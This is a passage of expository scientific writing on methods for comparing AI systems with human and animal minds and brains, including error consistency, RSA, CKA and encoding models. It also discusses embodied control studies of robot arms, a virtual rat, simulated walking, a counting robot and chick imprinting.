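In one of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, people and networks had to name pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had the best results at the time on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their likeness to primate brains and behaviour. Its average κ with people was only 0.066. It made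 largely the same mistakes as ResNet-50, with a κ of 0.711 between them.

A low κ between equally accurate systems is good evidence that they work differently. A high κ is weaker evidence that they work the same way, because different methods can produce the same results. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different steps but always return the same list.

A low κ is hard to interpret when the person and the network differ in accuracy. If a person gets 80 percent of pictures right, and a network gets 95 percent right and fails only on pictures the person also gets wrong, then both are right or both are wrong on 85 percent of pictures. Agreement expected by chance is 77 percent, so κ is only 0.35, the highest score possible with those accuracies. If the network made no mistakes, κ would be 0 whichever pictures the person got wrong. A very capable machine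 may therefore look unlike people on this measure only because it is better at the task.

The scores are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a well-known dataset. They re-examined the 52 networks in that dataset and confirmed that people resemble one another more than the networks resemble people. But each network's interval overlapped with its neighbours' intervals, so networks with similar scores could not be reliably ranked. They recommend at least 1,000 trials for each system, on a task hard enough to keep accuracy near 75 percent. Meeting those conditions is easy with photographs but much harder with a robot that has to pick up real objects.

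### How long learning takes

Two learners can reach the same skill after very different amounts of practice. The earth mover's distance measures this difference by comparing the full distributions of their learning times. Comparing only the averages would miss a lot, because an agent that learns half its tasks immediately and the other half very slowly could have the same average as a steady learner. Each distribution is like a heap of earth along a line, higher where more of the learning times fall. The distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves.

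When both sets contain the same number of learning times, researchers calculate the distance between them by sorting each set, pairing the times in order, and averaging the gaps. They often take logarithms first, so that going from 50 to 100 steps counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000. If people need 50, 100 and 200 steps to learn three games, and an agent needs 100, 200 and 800, the gaps in natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.69 and 1.39, and the distance is 0.92.

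In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare people and machines that had to work out the rules of simple video games by playing them. They counted the steps before the first win on each level. The distance from the human distribution was 0.28 for the closest of eight language models and 3.22 for EfficientZero, a reinforcement learning agent.

When players repeated a level they had already won, however, people needed a median of 32 steps to win, EfficientZero needed 40, and the language models needed between 45 and 88. EfficientZero's distance from people was 0.42, close to the best language model's 0.39 and well below the worst one's 0.96. Some of the language models had replayed their first winning route, including its detours. So one system can discover rules about as fast as people do but use them less efficiently, while another learns far more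 slowly but ends up playing about as efficiently as people.

These distances depend on what researchers count. The smallest language model solved only 12 of 108 levels, while people, who moved on to the next level whether or not they had won, solved 75 percent. The model's distance from people was still below 0.49, because levels that a player never solves add no learning time. Botos and colleagues also included EfficientZero's practice on warm-up levels in its total, but left out the language models' training on text and everything people had done before entering the laboratory. The measure therefore compares how quickly players adapt to a new game given what they already know, and can't show that two minds developed in the same way.

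### Comparing representations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how an artificial neural network and a brain each arrange the same set of things by similarity. This avoids having to match the network's artificial neurons, usually called units, to neurons in the brain. A network may have thousands of units, and none of them corresponds to a particular neuron.

The researcher presents the items to each system and records a pattern of activity for every item. Within each system, the researcher then measures how different the patterns are for every pair of items. Four objects would give a four-by-four table, but an object does not differ from itself and each pair appears twice, so only six numbers matter. Here are invented ones for a person and a robot:

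| Pair | Person: dissimilarity | Person: rank | Robot: dissimilarity | Robot: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug and bowl | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mug and apple | 0.6 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Mug and ball | 0.8 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Bowl and apple | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Bowl and ball | 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Apple and ball | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two scales differ, so RSA usually compares the ranks. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

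ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54. A score of 1 would mean that the person and the robot ranked all the pairs in the same order. They differ most on the bowl and the ball, which the person ranked as the least similar pair and the robot ranked near the middle.

If the researcher had left out the ball, the remaining three pairs would be in the same order for both, and the score would be a perfect 1. Leaving out any other object instead would give 0.5, with no change in the person or the robot.

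Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) found the same thing with real data when they tested RSA on vowels in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*. Vowels provide an independent check because two resonances of the vocal tract give each one a position on a chart, and researchers can calculate those resonances from a recording without using the networks under test. The study measured how much better trained speech networks reproduce the chart than simple descriptions of the sound's frequencies do. In English, the networks' advantage was about 0.05, but choosing a different set of five vowels changed it by 0.146 on average. The number of vowels in the set made no measurable difference. The ranking of the systems was more stable, except when the sets were as small as five.

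Networks with the same designs but random weights, which had learned nothing, scored about 0.50 across 15 languages, compared with 0.90 for trained networks and 0.85 for the simple frequency descriptions. A score of 0.5 on such a test may therefore reflect only how the network is built. Reporting each network's score at its best layer favours networks with many layers, and this accounted for 46 percent of the trained networks' apparent advantage.

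Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables of items, but it fills them with overlaps in place of distances. The researcher subtracts each unit's average activity, then takes every pair of items, multiplies their two patterns unit by unit and adds up the products. This produces a table K for one system and a table L for the other, and the score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

A CKA of 1 means the two tables are identical apart from scale. CKA uses the sizes of the entries, not only their order, so a few items with very strong activity can dominate the result. Khaous and Wisniewski write that other researchers have pushed CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes. On the vowels, however, CKA and RSA ranked the 27 systems almost identically (correlation 0.97), and the choice of measure mattered less than the choice of vowels.

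Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, showed that RSA and CKA can both miss a deliberate difference between networks. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and in half of them an extra training term made units specialise in particular digits. Both groups got about 98.5 percent of digits right, and neither measure could distinguish them. RSA was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both.

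A measure of how the units divide up the work did separate the groups, with scores of 0.958 and 0.502. The groups also differed on heavily blurred digits, where the ordinary networks averaged 31.8 percent and the specialised ones 28.2 percent. That gap is small, and RSA isn't designed to detect which units do what. But the result matters to anyone who hopes to predict a machine's behaviour from its resemblance to people, because a resemblance found under familiar conditions may not hold under unfamiliar ones.

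### Predicting brain activity

An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's internal activity. Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used one in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* to study people playing video games in a brain scanner. Every two seconds, the scanner measured blood oxygen, a delayed sign of nerve activity, at many thousands of small locations in the brain. The researchers gave the networks frames from the same games and recorded the networks' internal activity.

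For each location, they then looked for weights w that predict the brain signal y at time t from the network's activity x a few seconds earlier:

y(t) ≈ w₂·x(t − 2) + w₄·x(t − 4) + w₆·x(t − 6) + w₈·x(t − 8)

The delays allow for the slow response of the blood. Ridge regression fits the weights by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, which makes it less likely to fit noise. The researchers fitted the weights on all but one of a player's scanner runs, then predicted the signal in the remaining run. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals.

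A high score means that a weighted sum of the network's activity contains much of the information in the brain signal. It doesn't mean that the network computes anything in the way the brain does, and several other factors can raise the score. One is the number of values the network supplies, since a regression can fit the brain signal more easily with thousands of numbers from a network than with eight from a simple agent. Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that such large regressions can inflate scores and fail to identify the networks that are brain-like. Oota and colleagues therefore compressed the networks' activity to 8, 64 and 1,024 numbers and repeated the comparison. Going from 8 to 64 raised the scores, but going from 64 to 1,024 made no significant difference.

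Brain activity during a game also depends on which buttons the player presses, which level is on the screen and how long the session has lasted. Botos and colleagues included these in the regression as separate inputs so that they could measure only what a network added beyond them. They also ran the analysis with untrained copies of three language models. The trained versions scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high, which is good evidence that the match with brain activity came from learning.

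Even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1, because the recordings contain noise. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by showing someone the same thing twice. If the two recordings correlate at 0.36, the highest correlation any model could achieve with one of them is √0.36 = 0.6. A model that scored 0.45 would reach 75 percent of the ceiling.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, think the noise ceiling is the wrong target. Brains differ, so one person's brain activity usually predicts another's less well than noise in the data would allow. They propose that a machine passes if it differs from brains no more than brains differ from one another, and its behaviour meets the same standard. On common tests of object recognition in macaques, networks already reach about 90 percent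 of the similarity between animals, but they fall far short in a region of the frontal cortex.

This is the better target for judging whether a machine thinks like a human, because people vary. It would be odd to call a machine unlike humans when it differs from one person only as much as another person does. This target also makes some past successes less impressive, because a test that current networks nearly pass may be too easy to tell them apart.

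### When the measures disagree

Measures of how human-like a system is can disagree about which systems are most human-like. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) examined existing scores for 80 image-recognition networks on 69 measures of likeness to people or other primates. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. The two networks that led the overall Brain-Score ranking came 71st and 75th when ranked by brain activity alone. They led overall because of their behaviour scores, which varied more than the brain-activity scores and so had more influence on the average.

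Some of this disagreement must be noise, since Klein and colleagues found such wide confidence intervals, but some has a clear cause. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that one network's activity can predict another's very well by regression even when the two score poorly on RSA. Regression can give zero weight to activity that has nothing to do with the task, whereas RSA counts all activity when it measures how far apart two items are. Once the irrelevant activity is removed, networks that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other.

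Systems can also score equally on a measure for different reasons. Oota and colleagues compared general vision-language models with models that had extra training in operating software and games. Both predicted brain activity about equally well. The researchers then prompted each model to choose an action or to analyse the scene, and tested how much the responses to each prompt added to the prediction. In the general models, 12.4 percent was unique to the action prompt and 9.5 percent to the analysis prompt. In the action-trained models, the figures were 25.6 percent and −8.2 percent, so adding the analysis made predictions worse. The extra training had changed how these models organised information about the game, which the overall score did not show.

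### Agents that choose their own inputs

Error consistency, RSA, CKA and encoding models all require both systems to receive the same inputs. This is easy to arrange with photographs, but a person and a robot in the same kitchen look in different places and open different cupboards, so they receive different inputs.

On the first level of one game, Botos and colleagues found that half of the players had made a unique sequence of moves within four steps. Because no two players went through the same situations, the researchers had no repeated recordings to estimate a noise ceiling. Their best correlations with brain activity were around 0.1, and nobody can say how much better a perfect model would have done. They suggest that future studies have players repeat levels they have already mastered or watch recordings of their own games.

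Researchers usually get around the problem by replaying a person's experience to the machine. This makes the inputs equal, but the machine, like the kitten in Held and Hein's trolley, sees what happens without controlling it. The language models in this study received the states of games that people had played, made no moves, and started afresh at every step. Removing 90 percent of the earlier history from their input hardly changed the scores. The match was therefore between how the models and people encode the current scene, and it gives little information about whether the models learn or plan as people do.

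Other researchers try to match an animal's experience by raising an artificial agent in a virtual copy of the surroundings where the animal grew up. Those who study movement may compare patterns of activity over time, such as the rotating ones that appear in the motor cortex during a reach.

Different bodies also make people and robots harder to compare. A person might judge a moving object's distance by eye while a robot measures it with a laser, and the robot's gripper can't make most of the movements of a hand. There may be no shared set of actions on which to compare their errors, and no obvious way to match their internal representations. In *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, Mastrogiovanni (2026) approaches this problem mathematically by asking how much two such agents need to agree to work together.

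In Mastrogiovanni's example, two agents wait for a moving object to arrive at a hand-off point. Agent A represents the object's distance and speed, and agent B represents the time remaining. To compare them, one converts both representations into an estimated time of arrival. If A observes the object at second 1, 8 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second, its estimate is 1 + 8/2 = 5. If B observes it at second 2 and represents one second remaining, its estimate is 2 + 1 = 3. This gives the pair (5, 3).

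Suppose the agents can find out only that their estimates differ by 2. The pairs (5, 3) and (6, 4) both fit, so the agents can't tell which pair they have. Whether this matters depends on the task. If they only need to act within three seconds of each other, both pairs work. But if the object arrives at second 4 and each agent must act within one second of that, both agents succeed with (5, 3), while agent A is too late with (6, 4).

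The general rule is that the agents agree well enough if all the situations they can't tell apart lead to the same result in the task. If C(q) is what they can learn by comparing their estimates q, and Θ(q) is whatever matters for the task, the rule is

C(q) = C(q′) implies Θ(q) = Θ(q′)

When the rule fails, the agents need extra information from the world, which Mastrogiovanni calls an anchor. A landmark that the object passes at a known time before it arrives would be enough, because it shows how far off A's estimate is, and the difference then gives B's error too. The agents need an anchor to act at the right moment, but not to act together.

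A low alignment score between a person and a robot need not be a problem, since they may differ only in ways that don't affect what they do together. A high score doesn't guarantee that they will succeed, because both can make the same mistake. If both wrongly expected the object at second 7, they would agree perfectly and both miss it.

The model is theoretical and covers only two agents and one fixed task. It also assumes a known way to convert each agent's representations into a common quantity. This conversion is simple arithmetic for a robot's distance and speed, but it may be the hardest part for the internal activity of a large network. Agents that share more tasks also need to agree on more, because a difference that is harmless in one task may matter in another. For example, someone who lives with a general-purpose robot would need to agree with it about far more than the timing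 of a hand-off.

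## What the body contributes

Muscles respond late, limbs keep swinging after a force on them stops, and sensors give noisy readings. A network that learns to control a body has to deal with all of this, as an animal's brain does. If the problem largely determines the solution, a machine with a body roughly like an animal's should learn to represent its movements as animals do, even if its training includes no animal data. Researchers have looked for these similarities in a robot arm, a simulated rat and simulated human legs. They have found several, but in most cases something other than the body explains part of the result.

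### A robot arm with artificial muscles

In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a flexible robot arm bent by twelve artificial muscles. Each muscle is a braid of rubbery fibres that contracts when an electric current heats it. The muscle's electrical resistance changes with its length, so it also works as a sensor, much like the stretch receptors in animal muscle. Other sensors report the joint angles, and cameras track the tip of the arm.

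A neural network reads the sensors and sets the twelve currents. Its middle layer has 512 recurrent units, which receive their own earlier activity as an input, so the network's output can depend on what happened a moment ago. The team trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = −(eᵀQe + aᵀRa) + b

Here e is the gap between the tip and its target, a is the list of currents, and Q and R set how heavily each counts. The network loses reward for being far from the target and for using a lot of current, and it gains a bonus b of 100 when the tip comes within 2 millimetres of the target. The training used no recordings of animals or people, so any resemblance to animals can't come from copying.

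The team trained the controller in simulation, varying the muscles' properties at random. The physical arm then reached its targets with a mean error below 5 millimetres, even when the team disabled up to three muscles. A controller that received only muscle lengths failed to reach its targets, but it succeeded once a second network estimated the position of the arm's tip from those lengths. Giving the controller more kinds of feedback made its recurrent units less active overall, while the muscles did about the same amount of work.

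Chen and colleagues then compared the network's activity with activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. When a monkey knows where it will reach but has to wait for a signal, its motor cortex is active although its arm is still. The arm can stay still because the activity's effects on the muscles cancel out. Suppose a muscle's command is the activity of one neuron minus that of another. If both rise from 3 to 5, the command remains 0, but if only the first rises, the command becomes 2. In the robot's network, too, activity early in a reach lay mostly in directions (combinations of changes across neurons) that had little effect on the muscles. The main direction of activity in the first 1.2 seconds was nearly at right angles to the main direction afterwards.

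That angle is weaker evidence than it sounds. The team measured it in a space of 30 dimensions, where two random directions usually meet at about 80 degrees or more. The arm also never had to wait for a signal, and the researchers chose where to put the boundary between the two phases. But the angle moved suddenly towards 90 degrees after about 2,000 training episodes, just as the arm began to reach accurately, so the network does seem to have learned the separation.

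### What rotates in the motor cortex

The more striking resemblance is in rotational dynamics, a pattern of neural activity that Mark Churchland and colleagues described in monkeys in 2012. The name describes how the activity looks when plotted. If the activity of two groups of neurons rises and falls, with the second group always a quarter of a cycle behind the first, plotting one group's activity against the other's traces a circle. A monkey's motor cortex produces patterns like this even during a single reach, which isn't a rhythmic movement.

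With hundreds of neurons, researchers first find a few combinations of neurons that capture most of the variation, then look for pairs of combinations that behave like the two groups. For one pair, x₁ and x₂, a pure rotation follows the rule

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁

where ω is the speed of rotation. At the point (1, 0), for example, x₁ is momentarily steady and x₂ is rising, so the point moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre. It always does, which is why it keeps going round. Researchers report how much of the change in activity the best-fitting rotation explains, as a number R² between 0 and 1. Smooth activity can look like a rotation by accident, so they compare the result with artificial data that have the same correlations as the real data but are otherwise random.

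The arm's recurrent units passed this test. Rotations were absent from the layer that received the sensor readings and from the commands to the muscles. The rotations were more consistent when the network controlled all twelve muscles independently than when it had only three control channels, the minimum for moving the tip in three dimensions.

A robot also allows experiments that would be hard to do in a monkey. Chen and colleagues sent only the main rotating pattern to the muscles, and the arm's tip moved at right angles to the direction of the reach. They concluded that the rotations steer the arm by correcting it sideways, while other activity carries it to its target. Cutting the connections of the units that contributed most to the rotations increased the error more than cutting the same connections of random units. Recordings of 141 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex produced a similar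 sideways pattern, although this is only a correlation.

### Is the body responsible?

Chen and colleagues also trained a network without recurrent units. Its rotations were much weaker and less coherent, which suggests that the rotations come partly from the network's architecture and not only from having an arm to control. But this network controlled the arm less well, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and poor control.

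An earlier study complicates the picture. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks had to return the arm to its place after a push, reach for targets, or follow a target moving at constant speed. The team also analysed recordings from monkeys. These are the values of R² for the best-fitting rotation:

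| | After a push | Reaching | Following at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrence | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Network without recurrence | 0.43 | 0.46 | similarly weak |
| Monkeys, motor cortex | 0.41 | – | – |
| Monkeys, areas that process touch and limb position | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |

Recurrence strengthened the rotations, but they did not depend on it. As Sani and Shanechi (2021) explain in *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations*, a network without recurrence always gives the same output for the same input, so any pattern that unfolds over time must come from its input, which here came from the arm. When a push displaces the arm and the arm returns, its position rises and falls while its velocity goes from positive to negative, so plotting position against velocity makes a loop. An arm that moves at constant velocity makes a straight line, which helps explain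 the low score in the last column. Rotations that look specific to the motor cortex are therefore partly a result of movements starting and ending at rest.

The two studies may differ on recurrence because their controllers received different sensor data. The simulated arm's controller received joint speeds, but the artificial-muscle arm's controller received only positions, angles and muscle lengths. A network with no memory can't work out speed from a single position, which could explain why the memoryless network controlling the artificial-muscle arm had weak rotations and poor control.

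Some of the resemblance also depends on choices unrelated to the body. Kalidindi and colleagues kept the simulated arm and the task the same but described the arm to the recurrent network by hand position instead of joint angles, and R² after a push fell from 0.55 to 0.20. It returned to 0.50 when they started training from a different random distribution of connection strengths, one that encourages strong internal activity.

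Feedback from the limb doesn't explain all the activity in real brains either. *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* reports that when monkeys tracked a target with delayed visual feedback, the timing of their small corrective movements changed with the delay, but the rotations in their brain activity did not. The researchers interpret the rotations as part of a running estimate of the situation, which the brain needs because its senses and muscles are noisy.

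Noise is probably the best reason to expect a body to shape a controller. Kalidindi and colleagues added noise to the muscle commands and found that networks with continuous feedback made smaller errors than networks that received only a brief pulse of feedback or none. A controller that runs through a fixed sequence can't correct an unexpected twitch, so learners with unreliable muscles face similar pressure to keep comparing where the limb is with where it should be. That explains why a monkey and a robot arm might arrive at similar solutions, but it gives no reason to expect similarities beyond the control of movement.

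### A virtual rat

In 2024, researchers at Harvard University and Google DeepMind gave a neural network a biomechanically realistic rat body in a physics simulator and compared the network with recordings from real brains. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the network received the path of a real rat's movement and learned to produce the forces that would generate that movement. Neuroscientists call this an inverse dynamics model, and many think that brains use something similar. To reach for a cup, for example, a person has to turn the arm's intended path into commands for the muscles.

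The network's activity predicted the activity of neurons in real rats' motor cortex and in their striatum, a deeper brain region also involved in movement. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of such models, reports that the network predicted the recordings better than alternative models did, including ones based on features of the movement itself. This is good evidence that the body matters to what those regions encode. A description of a rat's movement leaves out the weight of its limbs and how moving one limb affects the rest of the body, but a network that has to produce the forces must account for both.

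The researchers also disturbed the network's internal variables. According to *The embodied brain* (2026), the results supported the minimal intervention principle, which holds that a good controller corrects only the errors that interfere with the task. For instance, a walking animal may let its stride vary a little but will correct a movement that would tip it over.

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) corrected *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* after finding a bug in their processing of the recordings. The bug had deleted some of the neurons' signals for short periods, which caused their quality checks to reject many usable neurons. The corrected analysis has 2,654 neurons from the striatum instead of 1,249, and 1,177 from the motor cortex instead of 843. The effects were similar in size and the conclusions did not change, so the correction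 if anything strengthens the result.

The main limit on the result is that the network learned by copying rats. Its reward depended on how closely it matched their recorded movements, so the experiment started with rat behaviour in a rat-like body and tested whether the network's internal activity would match the rats' too. It could not show whether a network that learned to use that body without copying would move like a rat, or represent its movements like one. Models of the macaque arm have a similar limit. *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes networks that reproduced recorded arm movements and predicted brain activity even in conditions outside their training, but those movements also came from the animal.

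Copying a movement also doesn't determine which muscles produce it. In *MIMIC-MJX*, a successor to the virtual rat's training method, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that many combinations of muscle activity can produce the same movement. Their simulated rat has no muscles, and the network turns its joints directly. The network copies movement very well, with a median error of about 7 millimetres, but a network could match a rat's every step and still use its body differently from the rat.

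A better test would compare real rats with a virtual one that had learned from tasks alone. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* describes an earlier virtual rat that learned to solve four tasks. Some of its network's activity encoded the strategy for a particular task, and some encoded movements common to all four. A brain could plausibly divide the work this way, but the researchers did not compare the network with rats' brains.

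### Learning to walk without a person to copy

Work on simulated human legs comes closer to this test. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained networks to walk in four simulated human bodies with between 18 and 90 muscles. They published a fuller version in 2025 as *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*. The networks never received a recording of a person to imitate. Their reward was

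r = r_speed − c_effort − c_pain

The speed term is highest when the body moves forward at 1.2 metres per second, a comfortable walking pace. The effort term penalises muscle activity, sudden changes in muscle commands, and the use of many muscles at once. "Pain" is only a number that stands for the risk of injury. It grows when a joint bends past its limit or when a foot strikes the ground with a force of more than 1.2 times the body's weight.

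With all three terms, the networks learned recognisably human walks. The team scored each walk by the share of the stride in which the hip, knee and ankle angles stayed within one standard deviation of the human average. This is a strict test, because a natural stride with slightly shifted angles can score badly. The best networks scored 73 percent in a 22-muscle body and 67 percent in an 18-muscle body that could move only forwards, backwards, up and down. The walks were also robust on uneven ground, which was not part of the training. There, the network in the 18-muscle body walked 10.4 metres on average, compared with 2.5 metres for a conventional controller based on reflexes.

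When the team removed the pain term from the reward, a network could save effort by forcing the knee backwards against its limit, which held the leg straight with little muscle work. When the team removed both effort and pain and rewarded only speed, the walks became less human and used more muscle activity. In trials of fast running, networks often crossed their legs and knocked them together, hopping instead of running, so the team added a penalty for collisions between limbs. A human-like skeleton and muscles therefore permit many odd ways of moving, and learning by reward will find them if nothing in the reward discourages them.

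The timing of the effort penalty also mattered. When it was strong from the start, the network's performance collapsed, probably because the safest way to avoid the penalty was to do almost nothing. The team therefore increased the penalty only while the network was walking well and reduced it when the walking got worse. They also tried simpler rules, such as minimising the energy used over a given distance. Some led to low muscle activity but less humanlike strides. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that saving energy is not enough to produce a human walk when the learning method is as flexible as reinforcement learning.

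More anatomically detailed bodies produced walks that were less human, which suggests that a human body is not enough to produce human movement. The match fell to 50 percent in the body with 90 muscles and 43 percent in one with 80. More muscles give the network more ways to make the same movement, which makes learning harder. Some details of the body may still help. The 80-muscle body was in a simulator with rigid tendons and simplified contact with the ground, and it swayed from side to side more than the 90-muscle body, which had elastic tendons. Because the two bodies also differed in how their muscles were arranged, it is unclear from this comparison which detail mattered.

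The networks did not imitate anyone, but the experiment still used human data. Schumacher and colleagues chose the weights for several terms in the reward by testing which values brought the walks closest to the human average, and they reported the most human-like network from ten training runs. One set of weights worked for all four bodies, which suggests that it captured something general about walking. It is unclear how human the walks would have been if the researchers had set the weights without human data.

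### Counting without fingers

All of these resemblances concern movement, but Lakoff and Johnson claim that bodies also shape concepts. Numbers are a good test of this claim because children often learn to count on their fingers or by pointing. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) tried to teach counting to a robot without humanlike fingers. A Franka Panda, a jointed arm common in research laboratories, moved from one object to the next while a camera on its wrist took pictures. A recurrent network received the pictures and the angles of two joints, and learned to give the number of objects, from one to ten, and to predict the joint angles. The training was supervised, using recordings labelled with the right answers. The network received no reward and did not choose the robot's movements.

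With a tenth of the training data, the network counted correctly 96.8 percent of the time, while a network that learned from the pictures alone reached 60.6 percent. Part of this gap comes from the choice of comparison. Both networks had already trained on ordinary photographs, which helped the first and hurt the second. Without that earlier training, networks that used only pictures scored up to 77.9 percent on the same amount of data. With all the data and no earlier training, the gap narrowed to 100 percent against 97.6.

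Shangguan and colleagues then paired the pictures from one counting sequence with joint positions from another. Accuracy barely changed, at 96.6 percent. They conclude that the movements gave the network no useful information about number. They think having to predict movements led the network to organise its activity smoothly over time, which helped it learn to count. They argue that coordination between sensing and movement over time matters more than having a human-shaped body.

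The scrambling undermines this conclusion, because it destroyed the coordination between the camera images and the arm's movements, yet the network counted just as well. Memory is a simpler explanation. The robot visited the objects one at a time, so larger numbers took more steps, and a recurrent network could do well by keeping track of the steps. The networks that used only pictures had no such memory. One processed single pictures, and the other averaged the features of all the pictures, which discards their order and number. A fairer comparison would give a recurrent network the same sequence of pictures without the joint data.

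The network's internal activity fits this explanation. It rotated as the count went on, and the final angle advanced by about 31 degrees for each additional object, so Shangguan and colleagues compare it to a clock. Rotations can therefore appear in a recurrent network that counts but doesn't control anything, which is another reason not to treat them as a sign of a mind formed by a body.

The network resembled people in other ways. It encoded neighbouring numbers similarly, and large neighbours more similarly than small ones, much as people find it harder to tell nine objects from eight than two from one. It learned small numbers before large ones, as children do, even when each round of training presented the large ones first. But the encoding was almost the same when the joint data were scrambled, and the training data contained more examples of small numbers, so these similarities probably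 come more from the task and the data than from the arm.

The experiment shows that a machine can learn to count to ten without human fingers. The researchers tested only one robot, so the experiment can't show whether a human shape would help.

### From movement to thought

Resemblance in motor control supports only modest claims about thought, as other animals show most clearly. Rotations in the motor cortex are well established in macaques, and the virtual rat's network predicts activity in the brains of real rats. But neither animal proves theorems or plans years ahead, so similar control of movement is not enough to establish similar thinking.

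One could reply that these animals share much of human thinking about space and objects, and that this is where the body should matter most. The evidence fits that view reasonably well. Bodies made a difference in these experiments when the task depended on forces, limb positions and feedback. In the one experiment on an abstract concept, counting to ten, it made no difference whether the movements matched what the camera saw. Counting to ten is only a small part of mathematics, so this result is weak evidence against Lakoff and Johnson, but it doesn't support them either. To test their claim, researchers would need to train identical networks in different bodies and compare the networks' concepts, which none of these studies did.

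People avoid forcing their knees backwards because it hurts, and they avoid wasting effort because it tires them. A robot with the same skeleton has neither reason unless its designers write it into the reward, as Schumacher and colleagues did in the walking experiments. Someone who watches a robot walk with a natural gait can therefore predict fairly well how it will take its next step, but not where it is going or what it would do to get there.

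## What the learner experiences

Two animals with the same kind of body can develop differently if one controls what it sees and the other doesn't, as Held and Hein's kittens did. For three hours a day over eight weeks, one kitten walked while another rode in a trolley, and only the walking kitten could connect each change in its view with a step it had just taken. Held and Hein concluded that animals must produce their own movements to learn to guide themselves by sight.

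In 1970 Hein and colleagues had each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it was carried. Later the kitten avoided an apparent drop when it used the first eye, but not when it used the second. Both eyes belonged to the same animal, so general fearfulness or sluggishness could not explain the difference.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and those kittens learned to tell a deep drop from a shallow one. The passive kittens in the original experiment may have failed because they had little reason to pay attention. Control and attention are hard to separate in a living animal, since an animal that steers itself probably also looks harder at where it is going. Researchers can separate them more easily in machines, because they can record everything one learner sees and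 replay it to another.

### Chicks and machines in the same room

Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues at Indiana University run what they call digital twin experiments, raising artificial agents in virtual copies of the chambers where newborn chicks grew up. A chick can walk on its first day and needs no parent, so researchers can hatch it in darkness and control everything it sees from then on. Chicks also imprint, forming a lasting attachment to a conspicuous moving object they see early in life and trying to stay near it. To test whether a chick recognises its object, researchers can show that object on one screen and a different object on another, and measure how long the chick spends near each.

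*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) used data from 35 chicks that each lived alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For five days, each chick saw one object rotating in front of one background picture. The object and the background always appeared together, so a learner that only recorded which things appear together would have had no reason to separate them. The researchers then showed the familiar object and a new one on every combination of three backgrounds, and from three viewing angles. Chicks spent well over half their time with the familiar object in all these conditions, even when it had a new background and the new object had the familiar background.

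The artificial agents had a simple virtual body and a 64-by-64-pixel camera. They could move forwards and backwards, turn, and look up and down. Since a chick's attraction to its object is inborn, the researchers gave the agents a reward as a substitute. At each step, the reward was the share of the agent's view that the object filled, so an object covering a quarter of the view earned 0.25. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The researchers then stopped all learning, as imprinting stops in chicks after the first few days, and gave each agent 1,080 test trials.

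All 30 agents with the basic design learned to approach the object, but none recognised it independently of its background. When both objects had the same kind of background, familiar or new, the agents did no better than chance. They still failed when Garimella and colleagues tried larger vision networks, a network with short-term memory or ten times as much training. They also failed with vision networks that other researchers had already trained on millions of varied images or videos, far more than any chick sees.

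The failure of these last agents is the most informative, because parts of their vision networks did separate the object from the background, but the agents didn't use that information. They could earn their reward without it, since going to the wall with the familiar background brought them to the object anyway. But the chicks' experience gave them no more reason to use such information than the agents had, so the chicks must have started the task with something the agents lacked.

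Garimella and colleagues think it may be a tendency to group things that move together. Young infants use motion to pick out objects before they can use colour or shape, and people who gain their sight after years of blindness also depend on motion. The team tried to imitate this with a camera filter that passed on only changes in brightness. When the observer stays still, such a filter removes the background and leaves the moving object. But the agents were moving, so the background changed too, which may be why the filter didn't help.

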